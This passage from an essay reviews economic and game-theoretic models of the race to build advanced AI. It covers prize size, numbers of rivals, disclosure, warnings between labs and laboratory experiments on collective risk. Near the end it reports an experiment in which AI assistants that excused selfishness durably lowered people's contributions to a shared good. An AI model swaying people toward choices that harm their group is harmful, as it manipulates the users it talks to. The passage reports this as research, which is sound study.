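Every ΔP so far holds the rival's behaviour fixed. *Against racing to AGI* considers the objection that once an opponent races, most of the danger is already present, so joining in adds little risk and greatly reduces the chance of defeat. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race no matter what. It replies that no opponent is certain to do so, and that a state which holds back makes its opponent less likely to race.

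The effect of one side's restraint on its opponent can matter more than the direct effect. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if at least one side races and zero otherwise, and a state thinks its opponent is 90% likely to race. If the state's choice doesn't influence its opponent, holding back leaves an 18% chance of disaster and racing makes it 20%, so racing adds only 2 points (ΔP). If holding back would lower the opponent's chance of racing to 50%, it leaves a 10% chance of disaster, and ΔP is 10 points. For the same gain from racing, a disaster would then need to be only a fifth as bad to make restraint worthwhile.

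The paper gives two reasons to expect such an influence. First, racing may convince an opponent that it must race too, or that an agreement is hopeless. Second, a state that is not racing can still use diplomacy or deterrence to change its opponent's mind. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how strongly a rival responds. It also argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI had yet begun, which made an opponent's restraint easier to imagine.

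Restraint could also encourage a rival to race. A rival that sees a leader slow down may decide that it can now win, as the laggard sometimes does in Roussel and colleagues' model. If restraint raised the rival's chance of racing from 50% to 90%, the chance of disaster would be 18% instead of 10%, and most of the potential benefit of restraint would be lost.

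## How the prize, the number of rivals and the least worried rival change the answer

Restraint can lower the danger and still leave a developer worse off than racing would. This happens when ΔV > *D* · ΔP, where ΔV is the expected gain from racing. ΔV grows with the gap between first and second place.

The economist Li Gan quantifies that gap in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. A higher share gets the lab to the end sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Each lab adds its own hazard to a shared total, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three own. The model includes no other harm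 from a catastrophe, so higher risk here means a higher probability of catastrophe.

If no catastrophe occurs, every lab keeps a business worth *B* and one of them also wins a prize. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. In the main version the prize is worth 3*B*, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

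Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the cut in hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. The next table varies only the size of the prize. In every row, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if all three labs go at full speed, which Gan treats as spending half their computing power on research. The last column uses Gan's formula to give what that chance would have to be for racing labs to choose exactly half.

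| Loser's payoff as a share of the winner's | Hurdle per month | Research share that labs choose | Resulting chance of catastrophe | Full-speed danger that holds research at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4.5% | 8% | 49% | 53% |
| One quarter | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| One tenth | 12.0% | 95% | 81% | 87% |

At the same level of danger, labs cut research to 8% when second place is worth half of first, but push it to the model's upper limit when second place is worth a tenth. Greater fear restrains labs in each row, but it takes more fear when the prize is bigger.

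The score contest in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms compete for market share, has the same property. With a starting hazard of 0.4 and the other settings as before, if the market splits evenly whatever the firms do, they stop at once. If a lead of one unit of technology captures 73% of the market, they may advance the technology as far as 1.7 units, and if it captures 88%, as far as 2.9.

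### Why the labs race at a 75% risk

In Gan's main version, the three racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximizes their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

These outcomes differ for two reasons. First, the labs compete for the prize. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own, so it ignores two thirds of the damage its speed could cause. Gan calls this second effect the hazard externality.

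The racing hurdle, the most hazard a lab will add to arrive a month sooner, combines these factors. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a lab because it gets its money earlier, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win. If the lab counted all the damage, these gains would justify adding 2.75% to the hazard. Because it counts only a third, it will add up to three times as much, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25% because no lab gets ahead and all the damage counts.

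Without the contest, the hurdle would be 0.75%, and labs would put 0.33% of their computing power into research, take 55 months and face a 12% chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first therefore closes 63 of the 69 percentage points (91%) between racing and the common rule. But removing the hazard externality first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 33%, so removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 27 points (39%).

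The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. Ignoring two thirds of the damage triples the effect of every private reason for speed, including the prize. Most of the combined effect is therefore attributed to whichever force is removed first. Gan reports both orders and their average, and repeats the calculation for a full-speed danger of 25%.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
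|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower danger, then, the hazard externality accounts for slightly more of the gap than the prize does.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% under safety cases as assumptions from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the rate at which computing power grows, a fixed 5% share for safety work, and that racing labs put half their computing power into research. Gan then used the model to calculate how strongly an early arrival must improve a lab's odds for labs to put that much into research. The model therefore shows that *if* real labs race this fast while believing the danger is this high, impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain it. It doesn't show that real labs race because of the prize.

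Labs might instead believe the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a much smaller prize is enough to explain the same speed. Below about 12%, no prize is needed, because the other two motives already push labs past the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%, though such general estimates should be lower than one that presupposes a full-speed takeoff. A fast race could therefore involve frightened labs chasing a large prize or calmer labs chasing a modest one. More alarming evidence would slow the calmer labs much more.

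Racing labs in the model do more research when the danger falls. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same 25% safety share, a common rule on research would cut it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

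Gan's other remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all three systems, so labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish reaches foreign rivals, which the model omits.

### More rivals

With the other settings unchanged, two labs in Gan's model put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four labs, the figures are 95% and 81%. Part of this increase comes from assuming that adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so each lab's own contribution shrinks as others enter. Gan also tries keeping each lab's contribution fixed. The hurdles for two, three, four and five labs are then about 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5%, so a lab in a field of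 five is no more reckless than a lab in a field of two. The total danger still rises because more labs could cause a disaster.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn get a similar result. Adding firms shifts the industry's fixed resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing although AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner.

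An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, and doom is worth −20 to everyone. With few firms and a 25% chance of doom, the winner expects 2.5. With more firms and a 40% chance, the winner expects −2, but a firm that loses to a rival expects −8. The critical number of firms is where the chance of doom passes one third. As Dziuda put it in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

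More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on the same threshold in the number of firms. In a market with few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend part of them on safety, but once the market passes the critical size, extra resources raise the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

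An earlier paper by one of the same economists points the other way. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each player choose how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest for a prize. They also make it more likely to cross an unknown threshold beyond which everyone suffers a catastrophe, and only the loosest player's choice matters for that. Let *v* be the value of winning divided by the cost of catastrophe, and *a* how decisive a technological edge is. If danger rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium with *N* players is

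*P* = 1 / (1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)*av*)),

up to the maximum that the technology allows. Take players who consider catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, and set *a* to 3, so that a player with restrictions 10% looser than two rivals' wins 40% of the time instead of a third. The chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players, 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. When *a* is 30, the same edge wins 90% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe with three players jumps to 39%, although nobody's fear has changed.

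Two players are the worst case here because, with more rivals, a player gains less by pulling ahead but adds just as much danger. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," but a small edge is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Competition can also slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage causes premature deployment, particularly when firms use similar technology, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Together, these models do not support a general rule that each developer becomes more reckless as the number of rivals grows. The claim that more rivals increase the total danger has better support, since it holds in both of Gan's versions and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Polborn's exception is small at moderate stakes, and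 it assumes that newcomers are at least as worried as the existing players.

### The least worried developer

That assumption matters because in Polborn's model the least worried player decides the outcome for everyone. A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival can relax them to match and improve its chance of winning without adding danger, because the loosest rival already determines the danger. So all players end up with equally loose restrictions, however differently they feel about catastrophe. They can stay at a given level only if no player wants to relax restrictions further, and the player who most wants to is the one who minds catastrophe least relative to winning.

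The formula gives these results for three players when *a* is 3. Worry here means how bad a player considers a catastrophe, as a multiple of how good they consider winning.

| Worry of the three players | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 6% |
| 10, 10, 1 | 33% |
| 100, 100, 1 | 33% |
| 10, 10, 5 | 11% |

A tenfold increase in two players' worry leaves the danger unchanged, while a fivefold increase in the third player's worry cuts it by two thirds. Once the third player is as worried as the others, the danger falls further only if all three become more worried.

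Polborn's players agree on the probability of catastrophe but differ in how they weigh catastrophe against victory. The same reasoning applies when players disagree about the probability. Suppose all three have a worry of 10, but one believes that loosening restrictions is only a fifth as dangerous as the other two think. All three then settle at a level of restriction that the optimist considers 6% likely to end in catastrophe and the other two consider 30% likely. The two pessimists would agree to tighter restrictions, but they gain nothing by adopting them alone.

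People can also change their minds about the trade-off. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, recalled that when he first heard a bomb might ignite the ocean or the atmosphere, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending humanity. In Polborn's terms, that puts the value of winning at zero. Compton later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project continued when calculations put the risk slightly below that. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

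For AI, this implies that alarm has to reach the least worried developer to change the outcome. A frightening result that convinces two cautious labs but not a third would make those two unhappier without making anyone safer. This holds only if the third lab can build something as dangerous as the others can.

### If rivals answer a pause in kind

In Polborn's model, each player chooses once, and nobody can reward another's caution. If they all choose at the same time, they may all end up with no restrictions simply because each expects the others to have none. Choosing one after another leads them to the safest equilibrium, but the least worried player still determines how safe that is.

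In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the less willing of two firms can veto permanent pacing, even though the firms can match each other's speed. Permanent pacing is sustainable only if each firm prefers it to a permanent race. This result holds for a wide class of profit functions, which may differ between the firms, as long as the hazard isn't too high.

Both firms in their model know the same hazard, but their worked example shows what would happen if the firms' beliefs differed. Suppose profits are discounted at 10% a year, and one firm puts the hazard of racing at 3% a year while the other puts it at 1%. The first would slow down if its rival did, but the second races whatever the first does, so the first does better by racing too.

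When firms can respond to each other's speed, the least worried firm must still be worried for mutual pacing to be stable, but only about half as much. If each firm had to fix its speed at the start, both would have to put the hazard at 3.3% a year or more. When they can respond in kind, 1.7% is enough.

A firm may also fear that nothing would persuade its rival to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that if two firms each think this is likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both would have been willing to stop.

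The veto is weaker where each developer adds its own danger. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. One alarmed lab can therefore reduce the danger, though most of it remains. In Polborn's model, one alarmed lab makes no difference unless it was the loosest of all.

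The other two labs slow down in this example because their chances of winning have improved, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But when one lab drops back, the contest among the rest can also become closer, which pushes them to speed up. Gan finds that when one of three or more equal labs slows slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than 3*B* with three labs or more than 8*B* with four. With a smaller prize, they speed up. A large prize therefore makes labs more willing to slow down when a rival does, even though it also makes them race harder to begin with.

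Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about what a single firm can do. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, sometimes to everyone's benefit. According to the Harris School of Public Policy account, a government project built for safety over speed could have the same effect. In both cases, rivals respond to a change in the competition they face. A worried developer may therefore be able to slow its rivals somewhat without making them more afraid, provided they believe its commitment.

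## What developers know about each other, and how far they trust it

A rival can respond to a developer's caution only if it finds out in time, which seems to be an argument for openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms do find restraint harder to sustain when they can hide what they are building. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take greater risks when they know how capable their rivals are.

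### When knowledge makes teams less careful

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The safety levels given earlier are for teams that know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's.

In a model with two teams, each team's capability can fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity. Weak teams choose less safety because they would probably lose otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The stronger team still wins, so the winner neglects safety only when both teams are weak.

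If both teams' capabilities are public, their choices depend on the capability gap, Δ. Suppose the leader picks a safety level of *s*. The weaker team can win by picking a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The weaker team therefore does better by undercutting whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the leader has to keep its safety level down to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

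The next table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all capabilities, with μ set to 2. As before, a disaster that causes a loss of *D* corresponds to an enmity of 1/(1 + *D*).

| Cost of disaster *D* | Enmity *e* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |

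In the top row, the race becomes more dangerous each time the teams learn more. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing. In the lower rows, teams think a disaster would be worse and take fewer risks, whatever they know. Openness also does less harm as that fear grows, and in the last row it is slightly safer than secrecy. A weak team that doesn't much mind losing will give way if it can see that it is behind, but will keep taking risks if it can't see its rival.

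Secrecy has a bigger advantage when skill counts for much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% if teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if they also know their rival's. A secret race is dangerous when both teams are very weak, which happens less often than the close match that makes an open race dangerous. Extra rivals can also make a secret race safer. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are seldom all weak.

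Total ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but it is hard to achieve. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how difficult AI would be to build. A company with an advanced system to test knows much more than those researchers did.

### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their race between two states, a state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

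1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 2 and 88% of the time when *m* is 20.

Under these rules, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/(*em*), capped at 1, which is full safety. With an enmity *e* of 0.9, they are fully safe when *m* is 2, but their safety falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6. The chance of disaster also depends heavily on the capability gap they discover. With *m* still at 6, it is 63% if there is no gap, 46% if the gap is 0.5, and 10% if the gap is 1.

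Disclosure can therefore help or hurt, and Emery-Xu and colleagues work out which effect is larger on average. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. As small leads become less decisive, evenly matched states that know each other's capabilities soon become careful, because cutting corners no longer improves their chances much. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capabilities changes more slowly, because it still expects to be behind. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the study, states that Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge holds only when small leads are highly decisive.

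Even then, openness may do little harm. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 49% chance of disaster for the same example, whether each state knows both capabilities or only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how bad the states consider a disaster. Raising the average cost makes the race safer, or at least no more dangerous, whatever the states know about each other. In this model, then, information affects how much danger remains but does not make the states race harder out of fear. They find that the race is more dangerous when the loser's safety work matters too, as it would if both states ran hazardous tests. If the two states' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only 55% as much safety as they would if just the winner's counted.

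Their historical cases are suggestive. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States also hurried after the Soviet Union openly demonstrated the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. They argue that Sputnik revealed a small gap, while the missile boasts suggested a large one that nobody could check. That fits the model, but they classified the cases when they already knew the outcomes.

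The atomic bomb project illustrates how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. They wrote when many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Developers who now believe the finish is near would be closer to the stage where publishing capabilities is dangerous.

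### Progress that a rival cannot see

The players in both of those models choose their safety level once, so none can respond to what another does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond, and secrecy then causes a different problem. In an extension of the model, each firm's new systems stay hidden for a fixed lag, *L*, before the firm deploys them, and they earn nothing and create no danger until then.

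A firm that secretly stops pacing and starts to race can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *L* is the time its rival takes to notice and *g* is the speed of safety work. The rival then races too, but it cannot close the gap, so the threat of retaliation is weaker.

The lag matters only when the hazard is between the model's two cutoffs. In that range, firms can keep pacing only if the lag is below a certain limit. Below the lower cutoff, they don't keep pacing at any lag. Above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm would rather keep to the safe speed even if its rival never reacted to a breach.

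In the earlier worked example, with profits discounted at 10% a year, the cutoffs are about 1.67% and 3.33% a year. The formula for the limit then gives these values:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 1.7% | 3 months |
| 2% | 2.6 years |
| 3% | 18 years |

Firms that face more danger can thus tolerate more secrecy. The lags are long partly because growth in the example is slow. Racing raises a firm's profits by only about 7% a year if its rival stands still. If every rate were ten times as high, the limit at a hazard of 20% a year would be about three months.

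It is also an equilibrium for both firms to race, whatever the lag and however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here than in their main model, one that doesn't require firms' threats to be credible.

They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by hosting evaluators from METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems. Their weakest assumption is that a hidden system is harmless. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If undeployed systems can cause a disaster, a secret race endangers the rival before it can respond.

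### Stopping first, or waiting to see

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can stop racing for good but learn of each other's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind, and it remains exposed to disaster until its rival learns of the stop and stops too. If the delay tends to be long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, even though both firms would prefer to stop together.

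In the main numerical example, if the discount rate is read as 10% a year, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 years. Doubling the hazard raises that threshold to 35 years. Here too, firms depend less on quick information when the danger is greater.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop, whatever happens. They call this type "crazy", but a sane firm that thought the danger was small could behave in the same way. Suppose the average delay is two years and the hazard of racing is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. How firms behave depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other would stop:

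- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once and another in which nobody ever stops.
- Above 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to hold out. Two willing firms may still race forever, but the probability of this has an upper bound, which is 25% when the odds that a rival is willing are twice the odds at the threshold.

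So little trust is enough because stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, compared with only 1.2 years for racing forever. At a hazard of 2 a year, the two limits fall to about 2% and 7%. At 0.6 a year, the middle range disappears and firms need 38% confidence. The hazards in this example have to be extreme, partly because racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50% a year. A smaller danger would not persuade a firm to stop even if its rival did.

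If firms plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to carry on until it sees that the other has really stopped. Faster detection strengthens this temptation, because a firm that waits spends less time exposed to danger that it could have ended. But faster detection also makes it more attractive to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

The table measures losses and gains in years of current profits. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would stop. A firm that stops when its rival never will loses 0.44, so at these odds it will take that risk only if stopping with a willing rival would gain it more than 4.8.

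| Average time to detect a stop | Cost of waiting to see, if the rival stops on the date | Gain from stopping first, if the rival would follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 5.6 | 1.2 | Willing firms can stop on an agreed date |
| 12 months | 3.1 | 3.5 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Perpetual racing is no longer certain |

The joint stop collapses once better detection cuts the delay below about 28 months. Being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months. Cooperation recovers weakly at first, since the chance that two willing firms race forever could still be as high as 90% with a six-month delay. With instant detection, that upper bound is 30%. Better monitoring helps far more when some trust already exists.

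All this assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a version in which the hazard remains after both firms stop, and stopping only prevents it from rising. Suppose the annual discount rate is 0.1 and further development adds 0.05 to the annual hazard rate. If the hazard rate is already 0.1, a firm stops unless development raises its annual profits by more than 25%. If it is already 0.3, the firm continues as long as development raises its profits by more than 12.5%. A greater danger that nobody can remove therefore prolongs the race, because firms have less future to protect.

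### What the rival sees, and whether it can still respond

The findings on openness conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, players learn each side's existing capabilities and then make a single choice. They can use this information to judge how close the race is, but not to reward a cautious rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still change their own course. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they suggest studying repeated races, in which states could use information to make their own restraint depend on their rivals'.

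Real disclosures often give rivals both kinds of information. If a company publishes test results for each new system, its rivals learn how far ahead it is, which could make a close race more dangerous. They can also tell from successive results whether it is keeping to an agreed pace. None of these models compares the two effects.

Inspectors could separate them by confirming that a company has paused, or is keeping to the agreed pace, without publishing how capable its systems are. Rivals would then know enough to reciprocate, with less encouragement to race when the gap between them is narrow. But *Racing to Ruin* suggests that distrustful firms might each wait for inspectors to confirm that the other has stopped. They should be less tempted to wait if pauses are reversible, because a company that stopped and found itself alone could start again.

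### Warnings that look like tactics

Developers also need to know how dangerous the technology is, but some of the best evidence may come from a competitor with an interest in slowing them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this problem using two hypothetical competing labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting signs of danger, and decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

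The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. The cautious observers in Zhou and colleagues' threshold game had a similar weakness when they waited for a high risk.

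Suspicion makes this worse, as an example with invented numbers (not the paper's) shows. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger is near, and a 90% chance that its rival would issue a warning if so. If the lab believes its rival would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no danger, a warning raises its estimate to 50%. If it suspects the rival would raise a false alarm half the time to slow the lab down, the same warning raises its estimate to only 17%. A lab that would start the safety project at an estimate of 40% would therefore start it in the first case and keep racing in the second.

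Tan predicts a different failure for warning shots, in which players believe the warning but barely slow down. Tan expects an accident to matter only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for instance by prompting regulators to impose liability or a windfall clause that makes the winner share its gains. The labs in the early-warning model might act on the same evidence if they trusted it and did not fear for their position.

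The paper's second result is that a lab that discloses evidence selectively, to make the danger look more severe, can undermine trust in everything it shares. To be as credible as possible, a warning needs evidence that the rival can come close to verifying for itself. In the invented example, a lab that could expose four out of five false alarms would return to an estimate of 50%, even if it still suspected its rival of raising them half the time.

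If checking the evidence behind a warning takes a system almost as advanced as the one that produced it, closely matched developers will find each other's warnings most credible. These developers also have the most to gain from cutting corners when they know how close they are. A trusted outside evaluator could check the evidence on behalf of rivals that are further behind.

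## What laboratory experiments show

In the models described so far, players either work out their best choice or copy whoever earns the most. Experimenters have tested how people really behave by having volunteers play simplified versions of these games for money. Most experiments were designed with climate change in mind, but one from 2026 represents a race to develop AI.

### A shared loss at three levels of risk

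In the 2008 experiment behind Santos and Pacheco's threshold game, Milinski and colleagues put 180 students into groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120, players kept what they had left, and the money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that everyone in the group would lose what they had left. Players knew the probability from the start, and ten groups played at each level.

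| Probability of loss | Groups that reached the target | Expected payoff if all give an equal share | Expected payoff if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |

More groups succeeded when the risk was higher, as the hopeful prediction implies. But at 10% risk, failing made sense, because a group that gave nothing could expect to keep more than one that met the target. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) prove in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that reaching the target can be an equilibrium in this game only if the risk is at least 50%. Players therefore clearly stood to gain by cooperating only at 90%, and half of the groups still failed at that level.

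The numbers are also small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.03 when comparing the five successes at 90% risk with none at 10%, but 0.14 when comparing them with the one success at 50%. The counts alone therefore show that 90% risk produced more success than 10%, but leave some doubt about whether it produced more than 50%.

Vicens and colleagues (2018), in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, repeated the 90% treatment with the same rules. Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) report in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games* that every group succeeded this time. They suspect that players tried harder because the money went to a specific reforestation programme. If so, how often groups succeed at a given risk depends a good deal on what they are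 paying for. The repeat tested only one level of risk, so it doesn't show whether raising the risk would have the same effect again.

People may also respond less to risk once they have settled into a habit. Szekely and colleagues ran a long-term version of the game and reported in 2021 that collective risk promotes cooperation. But Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, point out that in those results, changes in risk affected players less once they had formed a norm about how much to give. FORRT's register of replications, in its entry *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, lists one follow-up with a mixed outcome, which compared play before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that contributions and success rates stayed much the same.

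Møller and colleagues' own experiment shows that arguments can change contributions while the risk stays the same. In it, 1,283 people played a five-round game with an 80% chance of loss whenever a group missed its target. Some of them could talk to an AI assistant before each decision. Assistants that urged cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that made excuses for selfishness had a larger and longer-lasting effect.

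### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The players in Milinski and colleagues' experiment knew that €120 would be enough. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment with a similar game in which some groups knew less. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, and according to Mokos and colleagues it helped.

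In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg then tested how the degree of uncertainty about a catastrophe threshold affects cooperation. They had 500 students play in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges, then decided once how many chips to buy.

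Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone plans to buy 15 chips. A player who buys one fewer saves €0.95 (the chip's price minus the five cents it returns to that player) but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody wants to cut back. Nobody wants to buy chips alone either, because one player can't reach the threshold. This is a coordination problem, much like an assurance game.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every value equally likely, the group has to buy 200 chips to be safe. A player who buys one fewer still saves €0.95, but now adds only one percentage point to the chance of disaster, which costs that player €0.15 on average. Everyone has the same reason to cut back, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to buy any chips. Each player would then end up with €16, compared with €30 if all had bought 20. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma, although the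 loss from disaster is as large as before.

If the range is *w* chips wide, contributing one chip fewer raises a player's expected losses by €15/*w*. A player gains by cutting back when this is less than €0.95, or when *w* is greater than 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg chose ranges with widths above and below 15.8.

| Threshold | Expected loss from one chip fewer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
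|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicts. When the threshold for avoiding disaster lay between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, every group bought too few chips to have any chance. With a range of 100 to 200, only one group in ten lowered the probability of disaster, by 7%. Trust also broke down in the two wider ranges, where players used their pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

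The formula also implies that players who fear disaster more can cooperate with a vaguer idea of where it begins, though the experiment didn't test this. The line is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so a larger loss lets a group cope with more uncertainty. If missing the threshold cost €30 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 to 31.6, and the ranges of 140 to 160 and 135 to 165 would both become coordination problems. For the widest range, the loss would have to be €95. A lower probability of disaster after a missed threshold would have the opposite effect, because it would shrink the expected loss.

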